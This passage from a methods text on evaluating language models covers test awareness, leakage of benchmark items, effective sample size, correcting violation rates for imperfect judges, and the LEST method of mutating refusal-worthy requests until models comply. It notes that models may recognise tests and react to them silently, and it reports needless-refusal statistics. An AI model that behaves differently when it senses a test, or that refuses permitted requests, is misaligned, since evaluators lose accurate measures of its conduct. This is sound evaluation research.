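The target may also recognise from an artificial case that it is being tested. Anthropic found with Petri that realism checks and better seed instructions roughly halved the rate at which Claude models showed this awareness. That rate counts only awareness that appears in the transcript, and a model might respond to the signs of a test without mentioning them. A transcript with no such remark is therefore weak evidence that the target believed the situation was real.

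Generated items can have a recognisable style even when they look natural to a reader. In the comparison of the Anthropic dataset, a simple classifier could tell model-written questions about power from human-written ones with 99 percent accuracy, although the researchers found this hard when they read a random sample. Better generation methods, together with topics from the human questions, reduced the classifier's accuracy to 70 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent if the classes were equally large. However, the classifier was trained on labelled examples, and telling two kinds of test question apart is different from telling a test from ordinary use.

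Models may recognise hand-written items as tests just as easily. XSTest, for example, asks for a fictional spy's social security number, which few real users would need, and a model trained on online discussion of XSTest has an additional clue. To measure how much recognition matters, a tester could write an obviously artificial and a realistic version of each scenario, with the same morally relevant facts, and compare the violation rates. Any difference would have to exceed the variation between repeated runs to be meaningful. As with Petri's more realistic scenarios, the tester would also need to check that the target had identified the relevant facts.

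### Leakage into training data

Published test items can leak into training data regardless of who or what wrote them. This risk, which GETA was partly designed to avoid, is as great for OR-Bench's 80,000 generated prompts as for XSTest's 250 hand-written ones. Generation helps avoid leakage only if the tester produces new items for each round of testing. Few researchers do this for moral questions. In the survey by Snoswell and colleagues, 66 of the 69 papers used fixed cases.

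Results from different rounds may not be comparable if each round uses new items. Deniz and colleagues ran their whole process three times and compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average tau for needless refusal was about 0.85, so the ranking depended little on which batch of prompts a model received.

Comparing scores on old and new items is a fair test for leakage only if the items are equally difficult, so the new ones should ideally come from the same writers or generator as the old ones. A model that has memorised the old items should then do worse on the new ones. On needless refusal, all 14 models did better on the new prompts, but this doesn't rule out leakage, because those prompts may have been easy enough to hide it.

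When Deniz and colleagues tested whether models decline harmful requests, by contrast, the ranking on fresh prompts was unrelated to the ranking on the older tests (tau = −0.02). Several models that had scored above 93 percent on the older tests declined fewer than 70 percent of the new requests. The researchers traced the mismatch in rankings mainly to the older score, although memorisation could also produce this pattern. The older score averages nine tests, seven of which measure whether a model declines harmful requests and two of which measure whether its output contains harmful language. When the researchers used only those seven, tau rose to 0.67. It is therefore worth checking that two test sets measure the same thing before blaming leakage for a difference between them.

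A generator can reproduce existing test items because it may have seen them in training. Gill and colleagues checked that their generated questions were not paraphrases of the original human-written ones. Deniz and colleagues favour prompts that differ greatly in meaning from those in older tests, which reduces this risk but may also take the new prompts off topic.

### Why a large count can mislead

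Variants of the same seed provide less evidence than the same number of independent inputs. To work out how much less, a tester can calculate the effective sample size, which is the number of independent inputs that would give an equally precise estimate. For n inputs with m variants of each seed, it is

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where r is the correlation between the results for two variants of one seed. If r = 0, variants are no more alike than inputs from different seeds, and all n count in full. If r = 1, the variants of a seed always pass or fail together, and the formula gives n/m, which is the number of seeds.

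The formula follows from the variance of an average. If each result has variance σ², the average of n independent results has variance σ²/n. When the results come in groups of m, with correlation r between results in the same group, the variance of the average rises to σ²(1 + (m − 1)r)/n because each result also varies with the m − 1 others in its group. An independent sample with the same variance would contain n/(1 + (m − 1)r) results.

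With r = 0.5, the same number of inputs can be worth very different amounts:

| Seeds | Variants per seed | Inputs | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 20 | 280 | 27 |
| 14 | 200 | 2,800 | 28 |
| 28 | 10 | 280 | 51 |
| 280 | 1 | 280 | 280 |

Generating ten times as many variants from the same 14 seeds increases the effective size by about one input. The effective size can't exceed the number of seeds divided by r, which is 28 here, however many variants the tester makes. Doubling the number of seeds and halving the number of variants per seed nearly doubles the effective size without adding queries.

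The first row matches the design of the "ethical fuzzing" test of protected attributes, which had a failure rate of about 79 percent. For one model, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points with 280 independent pairs and about 15 with an effective size of 27. The value of r is unknown, but the tester could estimate it by checking how often variants of the same seed share an outcome.

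All this applies only to estimates meant to hold beyond the seeds. A tester who only wants to know how the target treats Anna's situation under different names needs variants of her question. In IssueBench, the thousands of templates are the relevant sample for a model's stance on cryptocurrency, but a claim about political issues in general rests on a sample of 212 issues.

Hand-written cases can also depend on one another. GPT-4 fully refused 16 of XSTest's 250 safe questions, and 13 of these were among the 25 about the privacy of fictional characters, one of the ten kinds of question. Including that kind raised GPT-4's overall refusal rate from 1.3 to 6.4 percent.

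A larger sample also does not reduce the error from invalid items. OR-Bench has up to 20,000 seeds with about four surviving prompts each, so at r = 0.5 its effective sample size would be around 32,000 and its margin of error about half a percentage point. That margin is smaller than the 1.8 percent of prompts that Cui and colleagues expect to be harmful, and far smaller than the error in the hard subset.

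### Combining the two kinds

Hand-written cases are best when the answer depends on the exact wording and someone has to defend the label. They suit the borderline cases of a specification, such as whether a tutor may show a worked example nearly identical to the homework. It is practical to write a few dozen cases and have experts argue about each one, but that is too few to reveal a rare failure or to show how much an answer depends on wording. Generated inputs are better for both purposes, and they are easier to replace when they leak.

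Testers can combine human writing with automated generation by having people correct a model's drafts. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), human raters assessed several Icelandic test sets and found only 20 percent of the questions in one machine-translated set free of flaws. A set that a model had generated and people had verified and corrected did much better, though some errors remained. For IssueBench, people instead prepared a few thousand templates and 212 issues, and a program combined them into prompts, so the human work stays the same however many prompts result.

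Testers can also use a hand-written set to check a generated one. For the rule against encouraging users to deceive their families, a tester could write 40 cases, generate 300 more from 300 different situations, and run both sets on several models. If a model does well on one set and badly on the other, as Claude 3 Haiku did on the questions about power, someone should read both sets before reporting either score. Some of the generated cases may no longer test the rule, or the 40 hand-written cases may leave out something important, such as lies about money.

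People should also check a random sample of the generated inputs before the test. If they read 100 and find none invalid, the share of invalid inputs is probably below 3 percent, by the 3/n rule. That limit applies to the whole set but not to the inputs that the models failed, where invalid items tend to be more common, as they were in OR-Bench's hard subset. The tester needs to check a separate sample of those.

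## Estimating a violation rate with an imperfect classifier

Even if every input is valid, a tester will get the wrong violation rate if the classifier mislabels the answers. The size of the error depends on how often the classifier is wrong and how common violations are. The error is usually worst when violations are rare, as developers hope they will be.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the base rate

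A classifier's sensitivity is the share of true violations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable responses that it leaves unflagged. The base rate is the true violation rate.

Suppose a target model breaks the rule against encouraging users to deceive their families in 2 percent of its answers. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 labels 10,000 of them:

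| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Acceptable | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 6.7 percent of the answers, more than three times the true rate. Of the 670 flagged answers, 180, or 27 percent, are violations. The judge wrongly flags only one acceptable answer in 20, but acceptable answers outnumber violations 49 to 1.

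With θ for the base rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, the general formulas are

flagged share = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

share of flagged responses that are violations = Se × θ / flagged share

Epidemiologists use the same formulas for medical tests, as *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains, and call the second quantity the positive predictive value. It changes enormously with the base rate, even if the judge stays the same:

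| True violation rate | Flagged share | Share of flagged responses that are violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 0.2% | 5.2% | 3% |
| 2% | 6.7% | 27% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 67% |
| 40% | 39.0% | 92% |

This judge would report a violation rate of 5 percent for a model that never broke the rule. It overstates low rates and slightly understates high ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that false positives and false negatives cancel out when the true violation rate is (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp), which is 33 percent here.

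Researchers often report only how often a judge agrees with people. The judge in the example labels 94.9 percent of the answers correctly, yet its estimate of the violation rate is more than three times the true rate. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge with agreement r can be wrong about a model's rate by as much as 1 − r in either direction. Such a judge is therefore guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if their true rates differ by more than 2(1 − r). RoleFUZZER's judge agreed with human raters about clear breaches 91 percent of the time, which would guarantee the right order only for models more than 18 percentage points apart. The error may be smaller than this worst case, but the agreement rate alone isn't enough to show that.

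### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A tester sees only the flagged share, p. If the tester also knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it is possible to work backwards to the base rate:

p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

p = θ × (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp)

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The last line is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and was designed for estimating disease rates from screening tests. In the example, it recovers the true rate:

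(0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 0.02

The denominator is Youden's J, a common measure of a classifier's quality. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags acceptable responses at the same rate as violations. As *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out, the formula fails when J is 0, because the labels then contain no information about the true rate.

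The correction is fragile when violations are rare. Suppose the judge's specificity is really 0.94, but the tester believes it is 0.95. The judge now flags 7.68 percent of the answers, and the formula gives

(0.0768 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 0.032

An error of one percentage point in specificity has raised the estimate from 2 to 3.2 percent. If the specificity is really 0.97, the same calculation gives an impossible violation rate of −0.3 percent. Mistakes about sensitivity matter much less, because in 10,000 answers ten points of sensitivity change 20 labels, while one point of specificity changes 98. If the sensitivity is really 0.80 instead of 0.90, the estimate falls to 1.8 percent.

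A tester who doesn't know the exact error rates can report a range. If the judge flags 6.7 percent of the answers and its specificity is between 0.94 and 0.96, the violation rate is between 0.8 and 3.1 percent. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a statistical method for testers who know only limits on a judge's error rates.

### Uncertainty from the human-labelled sample

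To estimate sensitivity and specificity, testers have people label some answers that the judge has also labelled. This sample is finite, so the estimates are uncertain, and the corrected violation rate inherits the uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give an approximate formula for its variance:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of answers that only the judge labels, and the human-labelled sample contains m₀ acceptable answers and m₁ violations. The three terms in the square brackets are the uncertainty from the test itself, the specificity and the sensitivity. Dividing by J² makes all three larger.

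Suppose people label 200 violations and 200 acceptable answers, and the judge labels another 10,000. The 95 percent margin of error is 3.5 percentage points, so the interval runs from 0 to 5.5 percent. If the tester treated the sensitivity and specificity as exactly known, the margin would be 0.6 points. Several standard methods make this assumption, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. Having the judge label a million answers would not noticeably narrow the interval, because 97 percent of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity.

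Choosing the right mix of answers for human labelling narrows the margin. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for the best mix, which in this example is about ten acceptable answers for every violation. With 364 acceptable answers and 36 violations, the margin falls from 3.5 to 2.7 points with no extra labelling. Even 36 violations may be hard to find, since 400 randomly chosen answers would contain only about 8. The tester could take the rest from a guided search, but the judge's accuracy on those may differ from its accuracy on ordinary violations.

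People could also label 400 randomly chosen answers and ignore the judge. If they found 8 violations, the interval would run from about 1 to 4 percent, which is narrower than either corrected interval. The correction is most useful when violations are common, when the judge is very accurate, or when suitable labels already exist from earlier tests.

Lee and colleagues tested their method on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The corrected intervals contained the true win rates about as often as they should, but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven judges they examined on this data would have given a more precise result than estimating the win rates directly from the same number of human labels.

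### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses a human-labelled sample differently. The tester doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity, but measures how far the judge's rate is from the human rate on the sample and applies that difference to the rest of the answers:

estimate = judge's rate on the large set + (human rate − judge's rate) on the labelled sample

Suppose the judge flags 6.7 percent of 10,000 answers. In a separate random sample of 400, it flags 27 answers (6.75 percent), while people find 8 violations (2 percent). The estimated violation rate is 6.7 + 2 − 6.75 = 1.95 percent.

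This estimate is unbiased, but its margin of error is 2.2 points. The human labels alone give a margin of 1.4 points, so the judge has made the result less precise. A later version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the judge only as much weight as it deserves:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the sample)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original estimate. The best value depends on how strongly the judge's labels correlate with the human ones. In this example it is about 0.26, which reduces the margin to 1.2 points. The 400 human labels then give about the same precision as 510 would without the judge.

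That is a modest reduction in human labels for 10,000 judge labels, and Dorner and colleagues prove that a large one is often impossible. When the judge is no more accurate at its task than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This limit applies to the example, because the target behaves acceptably in 98 percent of its answers and the judge labels only 94.9 percent correctly. In experiments on two benchmarks, reductions of more than half were rare and occurred only when strong models judged much weaker ones.

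Prediction-powered inference also requires the labelled sample to come from the same population as the unlabelled answers. The Rogan–Gladen correction can use a sample with a different violation rate, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, the correction remained accurate when the two rates differed, but prediction-powered inference did not. When the populations match, prediction-powered inference is usually the better choice. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++, a variant of prediction-powered inference, more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction, according to Fiedler (2026) in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*.

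### How a judge can rank equal models apart

A judge can have different error rates on two models, which distorts the comparison between them. Suppose models A and B both violate a rule in 2 percent of their answers. A's answers are terse, while B often sympathises with users before advising them, and the judge sometimes misclassifies sympathy as approval. Its sensitivity is 0.90 for both models, but its specificity is 0.97 for A and 0.93 for B. The judge therefore flags 4.7 percent of A's answers and 8.7 percent of B's, so B appears to violate the rule almost twice as often.

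Correcting both rates with the judge's average specificity of 0.95 widens the spurious difference between A and B, because the formula divides that difference by J. The estimates become −0.3 percent for A and 4.3 percent for B. The difference grows only slightly here because J is 0.85, but it would more than triple if J were 0.3.

Fiedler found this effect in real data. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions in mathematics and biology. These are not normative questions, but they have known answers, so Fiedler could compare each estimate with the truth. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points:

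| Subject and judge | True lead | Judge's raw labels | Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | PPI++, separate samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

The models were nearly equal in mathematics, but both judges placed Gemma behind. In biology, Gemma was ahead, but the judges' labels put it behind. Using one set of error rates for both models increased the error every time, and the 95 percent intervals excluded the true value. PPI++, with a separate human-labelled sample for each model, estimated the difference well in mathematics. In biology, it correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead about threefold.

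In biology, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, where its labels were almost uninformative. That gap was a warning sign, but in mathematics the gap was small enough to be due to chance and the shared correction still failed. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J separately for each model, with intervals, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models.

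### Style, length and refusals

The style of an answer affects how classifiers label it. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers in different styles, then ran several safety classifiers on them. With a storytelling style, the share of unsafe answers that were missed rose by 24 percentage points for HarmBench's classifier, 20 for ShieldGemma and 12 for WildGuard, while human judgements showed almost no change. A model that tends to answer in stories could therefore look safer than an equally harmful one that writes plainly. Bullet points slightly improved the classifiers' accuracy.

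Longer answers also tend to win comparisons, but this is partly a human preference. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, analysed 49,938 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. An increase of one standard deviation in length raised an answer's chance of winning by 11 percentage points with users, 6 with GPT-4o as the judge and 14 with Llama 3 70B. GPT-4o therefore gave length less weight than users did, and Llama gave it slightly more.

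Pasch mainly studied refusals, which matter more for normative questions. Answers that declined a request on ethical grounds won 8 percent of comparisons when users were the judges, 31 percent when GPT-4o was and 27 percent when Llama was. GPT-4o also declares fewer ties than users do, which would alone produce more wins. However, its extra decisions were split about equally between wins and losses for ordinary answers, while for ethical refusals nearly all of them were wins and the share of losses stayed at about 50 percent. GPT-4o therefore seems to favour such refusals more than users do.

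Users can be wrong about refusals, since someone who asked for help with a fraud may resent a justified one. Pasch takes no position on who is right. But a judge with this preference would be poor at measuring needless refusals, because it might rate many of them as justified.

### The wording of the judge's instructions

A judge's error rates can also change with its instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) compares 12 versions of a judge's prompt that share the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to label six models' answers to 400 harmful requests. It labelled between 13.3 and 37.5 percent of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful, depending on the version. Most of this variation came from wording that seemed equivalent, such as calling the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" instead of a "senior AI safety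 evaluator".

The effect was largest where the standard is debatable. On requests involving copyright, the harmful share varied by 40 percentage points, while on harassment the judge found nothing harmful under any prompt. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks, but several in the middle changed order. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which prompt was most accurate, but the results mean that testers need to estimate sensitivity and specificity again whenever they reword the judge's instructions.

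Changing the classifier can matter as much. Fasching and Lelkes compared seven moderation systems in *Model-Dependent Moderation* and found that they disagreed about which content was hate speech. One of the seven was Perspective, which EvoTox uses to score toxicity.

### Preference for a judge's own answers

A judge may prefer its own answers, which would matter whenever the judge is also one of the models under test. This bias is hard to measure, since a good model may rate its own answers highly because they are good. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes a stricter test, which checks whether a judge favours its own inferior answers more often than similarly inferior answers by another model.

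Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style as a factor by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200, and repeat the task 30 times. The models then scored all the selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 did so by more than a point, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, the remaining judges' average preference for their own selections was 0.003 points.

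They then told the judges which model had made each selection, sometimes falsely. A selection described as the judge's own scored about 0.4 points higher than the same selection described as another model's, regardless of which model had made it. Testers can avoid this effect by not telling the judge which model made each selection.

Hiding which model wrote an answer may not be enough when judges read full answers, because a judge could still respond to a familiar style. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared where judges ranked their own answers to medical questions with where other judges ranked the same answers. Every judge favoured its own answers, though the size of the preference depended on the method of measurement. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that the style of the answers affects self-preference. Choosing a different judge from the same company may not solve the problem,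 since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models from their own family.

### Error rates on moral content

Skórski and Landowska (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, measured how well language models recognise moral content in tweets and Reddit comments written by people. The models had to mark which of the five foundations in moral foundations theory (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) each post expressed. The study is useful because it reports both false positives and false negatives, but it did not test whether the models could recognise violations in another model's answers.

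The models missed many positive cases. With a simple prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 69.5 percent of the Reddit comments that expressed sanctity and wrongly marked 6.4 percent of the others as expressing it. These rates give a sensitivity of 0.305, a specificity of 0.936 and a J of 0.24. A Rogan–Gladen correction with this J would multiply any error in the flagged share by about four.

In the published Reddit results for a more elaborate prompt, the rows for Claude 3.5 Haiku and o4-mini are identical to three decimal places in every category. This is almost certainly a copying error, because the two models' results differ in the other tables. The paper also uses these rows to calculate the prompt's effect on each model, so the calculated effect is probably wrong for at least one of them.

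The rows for DeBERTa, a smaller model that the researchers trained for the task, contain another inconsistency. Its miss rate and its recall (also called sensitivity) should add up to 1, but for authority on Reddit they are 0.137 and 0.638. The columns may use different cut-offs, but even then DeBERTa's miss rates are not safe to compare with those of the other models.

The definition of truth had an even larger effect. The Moral Gap study counted a foundation as present if any annotator had marked it. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, returned to the same collections with a statistical model that estimates each annotator's reliability and the true labels together. Claude Sonnet 4's error rates on Reddit changed as follows:

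| Foundation | Missed, any annotator | Missed, estimated truth | Wrongly marked, any annotator | Wrongly marked, estimated truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 57.3% | 16.5% | 14.4% | 17.2% |
| Care | 31.6% | 5.3% | 19.2% | 15.2% |
| Fairness | 49.3% | 12.3% | 20.1% | 27.2% |
| Loyalty | 53.5% | 8.7% | 10.0% | 19.5% |
| Sanctity | 69.5% | 7.9% | 6.4% | 9.5% |

The first study concluded that language models systematically overlook moral content, and the second that they overlook far less of it than people do. The prompts also differed, so the definition of truth may not explain the whole change, but both definitions have an obvious bias. If one annotator's mark is enough for a comment to count as moral, the model can be wrongly scored as missing moral content whenever an annotator is careless. If three annotators each independently mark 10 percent of irrelevant comments by mistake,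 about 27 percent of those comments would count as moral.

The second definition probably overstates the language model's accuracy, because the statistical model counts the language model as another annotator. Reddit comments had about 3.4 human labels on average, so the language model supplied nearly a quarter of the labels used to estimate the truth it was graded against. However, an independent expert agreed with the models on most of a selection of posts where they had found much more moral content than people had. Some of the examples are debatable, though. In one, Claude applied the "sanctity" label because a commenter objected to a therapist breaking a client's confidence.

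### Truth when raters disagree

The formulas above assume that every response either is or isn't a violation. Lee and colleagues state this in a footnote as the assumption that people agree about each response or that a fixed procedure settles their disagreements. For many normative questions, people don't agree, and the choice of procedure changes the result.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, describe the choice as a cut-off. A response counts as positive if at least a certain share of raters would label it so, and they call the size of that share a policy decision. Suppose a large panel reads 100 answers to questions like Anna's. Ninety percent of the raters object to 2 of the answers, 60 percent object to another 4, 30 percent object to another 10, and nobody objects to the other 84. A judge flags the first 6.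 Its error rates depend on the cut-off:

| An answer is a violation if | Violation rate | Judge's sensitivity | Judge's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 25% of raters object | 16% | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| At least 50% of raters object | 6% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| At least 75% of raters object | 2% | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The judge's labels are the same in every row, yet they are perfect by one standard and miss most violations by another. Prediction-powered inference has the same difficulty. If one randomly chosen rater labels each answer, the method estimates the average share of raters who object, which is 7.2 percent here and matches none of the three violation rates.

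Requiring raters to choose a single label also hides information. Anna's model might reply, "It's your decision, but he may find out." A rater could reasonably call this either acceptable or a violation. If raters in doubt tend to accept an answer and a judge in doubt tends to flag it, they will appear to disagree even though they read the reply the same way. Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting raters select every label they find reasonable. They tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity, and the judge that looked best by the usual agreement measures performed 34 percent worse than the one they selected after accounting for this ambiguity.

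A judge can agree with human raters on every label for different reasons, and may then disagree with them on other cases. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared people's and models' verdicts and reasons on 500 moral cases. The models often matched the majority verdict but gave different weight to considerations such as harm, respect and promise-keeping. For example, a judge might condemn Anna's excuse because her brother will struggle without help, while the raters condemn it because it is a lie. They would probably disagree if her brother had plenty of other helpers, so error rates measured accurately on the first kind of case could be wrong for the second. *Moral Orientation and Calibration* proposes separate measures of whether a judge considers the same moral dimensions as people and, if so, whether it weighs them differently.

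A classifier's error rate on contested questions therefore depends on who the raters are, what they are asked, and how many of them have to object before a response counts as wrong. A tester who states all three can use the corrections in this section. It also helps to repeat the calculation with other cut-offs for the number of objections. If one model has a higher violation rate than another at every reasonable cut-off, the tester doesn't need to settle on one cut-off to compare them. If the order changes, collecting more labels won't settle which model behaves better, because the answer depends on the cut-off.

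## From flagged responses to confirmed violations

The corrections for classifier errors estimate how many violations there are, but they can't identify which responses are violations. A developer who wants to fix the target model needs the actual cases, so somebody has to read the flagged responses.

Some flagged cases are false positives because the mutation changed the question. Suppose the seed question is whether Anna can tell her brother she is ill, and a program rewords it as "Should Anna tell her brother if she is ill?" If the target answers no to the first question and yes to the second, a tester who expects the same verdict will record a violation, although yes is a good answer to the new question.

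In other cases the question is fine but the classifier has mislabelled the response. For example, the target might draft a message in which Anna apologises to her brother and tells him about the party. The classifier could mistake this for the false excuse simply because it is also a ready-made message to the brother.

Both errors are common even in simpler tests. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) applied 36 metamorphic relations to tasks such as answering questions about a text and deciding whether a film review is positive. People read 937 of the apparent failures and upheld about 62 percent. The most common reason for rejecting one was a faulty change to the input. According to *LLMORPH* (2026), which presents the tool used for these tests, the share of false failures ranged from 0 to 70 percent, depending on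 the relation and the task.

### How LEST generates and flags cases

The models in those experiments failed 18 percent of the tests on average. Far fewer flagged cases may be confirmed as violations when violations are rare, as they were for LEST, the method in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*. The researchers began with the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the public reports in which Anthropic and OpenAI describe how their models behave in safety tests. Three researchers read 178 statements that a program had extracted and kept 56 as safety claims. They judged that prompts could test 29 of these, and that for 11 of the 29 a wrong answer to a request would count against the claim. An instance of compliance would instead support the claim that models occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts.

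The seeds were 97 requests that a model should refuse, taken from a published test set called SORRY-Bench. LEST mutated them in a loop:

1. Pick a prompt at random from a pool, which at first contains only the seeds.
2. Apply one of seven mutation operators, also chosen at random.
3. Discard the result if it is ungrammatical, much less natural than the seed, too far from it in meaning or almost identical in wording.
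4. Otherwise add it to the pool, so that later mutations can build on it.

After five runs of 20 minutes, the researchers selected a varied set of 1,836 mutated prompts. They considered the most heavily mutated ones first, which probably increased the risk that a prompt had drifted from its seed.

This table illustrates the operators with harmless examples. A "test" is one mutated prompt sent to one model that had refused the original. Since a prompt can go through several mutations, the counts refer to the last one:

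| Operator | Example | Tests | Flagged | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Suggest a gift for my aunt" → "What would make a good present for my aunt?" | 1,143 | 95 | 8 |
| Word substitution | "a good café" → "a decent café" | 965 | 50 | 4 |
| Identity substitution | "a Hindu wedding" → "a Sikh wedding" | 591 | 100 | 3 |
| Modifier insertion | "paint a fence" → "neatly paint a fence" | 446 | 32 | 3 |
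| Deletion | "neatly paint a fence" → "paint a fence" | 226 | 33 | 1 |
| First to third person | "Where can I buy a kite?" → "Where can a person buy a kite?" | 36 | 1 | 0 |
| Third to first person | "Where can someone buy a kite?" → "Where can I buy a kite?" | 10 | 1 | 0 |

Three classifiers, WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and GuardReasoner, labelled every response as a refusal or compliance by majority vote. LEST flagged a case when a model had refused the seed but complied with the mutated version. Both models refused more than 95 percent of the seeds, which left 3,417 tests in which such a change was possible. LEST flagged 312 of these, or 9.1 percent. Three researchers read all the flagged cases and confirmed 19 as violations, which is 6.1 percent of the flagged cases and 0.6 percent of the tests.

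### Where the other 293 cases went

The reviewers first asked whether the mutated prompt kept the harmful intent of its seed. If the answer was yes or unclear, they asked whether the response really complied:

| Verdict | Did the prompt keep its intent? | Did the response comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 88 | 19 |
| No | 159 | 94 |
| Unclear | 47 | 13 |
| No consensus | 18 | 9 |
| Total | 312 | 135 |

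Of the 312 flagged prompts, only 88 (28 percent) had clearly kept their intent, and only 19 of those (22 percent) had drawn a compliant response. Those 19 were the only confirmed violations. The majority of the classifiers was wrong about at least 94 of the 135 responses that the reviewers assessed. Either the lost intent or the classifier errors alone would have made 312 useless as a count of violations.

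The mutations had looked much better in an earlier check. The researchers read a sample of 150 mutated prompts, flagged or not, and found that 134 (89 percent) had kept their intent. We can use the two figures to estimate how strongly flags favour faulty mutations. By Bayes' rule,

odds among flagged cases = odds among all cases × ratio of the flagging rates

The odds that a mutation did *not* get a clear yes are 224 to 88 among the flagged cases, or 2.55, and 16 to 134 in the sample, or 0.12. The ratio is therefore

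2.55 / 0.12 ≈ 21

So the classifiers were roughly twenty times as likely to flag a case if the reviewers did not judge that its mutation preserved intent. If the sample is representative of all 3,417 tests, LEST flagged about 61 percent of the tests with such mutations and 3 percent of the others.

A well-behaved target refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so we should expect it to switch from refusal to compliance whenever a mutation makes the request harmless. A test that looks for this switch will therefore reliably flag these broken mutations.

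The figure of twenty is approximate. Only 16 prompts in the sample had failed the check, so chance alone makes any ratio from about 12 to 38 plausible. The researchers also sampled separately from different groups of prompts, so the sample's proportions may not match those of the full set. The 224 include 65 cases that were unclear or without consensus. If we count only the 159 clear failures, and assume that all 16 in the sample were clear too, the ratio falls to 15.

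When violations are rare, mislabelled responses also concentrate among flagged cases, because false alarms easily outnumber correct flags. When failures are common, the errors are more evenly spread. *EMBERS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fuzzed AI agents that answer factual questions by searching the web. In one setting, the judge marked 502 of 1,233 answers wrong. People checked 384 flagged and unflagged cases from across the experiments and found that the judge was right 88 percent of the time, with about as many errors among flagged cases as among unflagged ones.

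Li and colleagues also checked inputs from an older tool, DR-Arena, and only 28 percent still asked for the same information as the original question. The judge was right about 59 percent of the answers to these inputs. It compared each answer with the reference answer to the original question, so some of its errors probably came from the changed questions.

### How the flags distort comparisons

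False flags would matter less if they were spread evenly, because comparisons would survive. In LEST they were not. Adding up the published counts for the two models gives these rates by subject:

| Subject | Tests | Flagged | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and bias | 1,225 | 209 (17.1%) | 5 (0.4%) |
| Mental health and self-harm | 948 | 60 (6.3%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Harmful and violent content | 1,244 | 43 (3.5%) | 13 (1.0%) |

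A developer who relied on the flags would work on fairness first and violent content last, but the confirmed violations suggest starting with violent content. All 19 confirmed violations come from just 11 combinations of a model and a seed, which is too few to settle the order. The classifiers flagged 11.5 percent of GPT-5.5's tests and 7.0 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's, but the reviewers confirmed 11 violations for GPT-5.5 and 8 for Claude Opus 4.8, a difference that could easily be chance.

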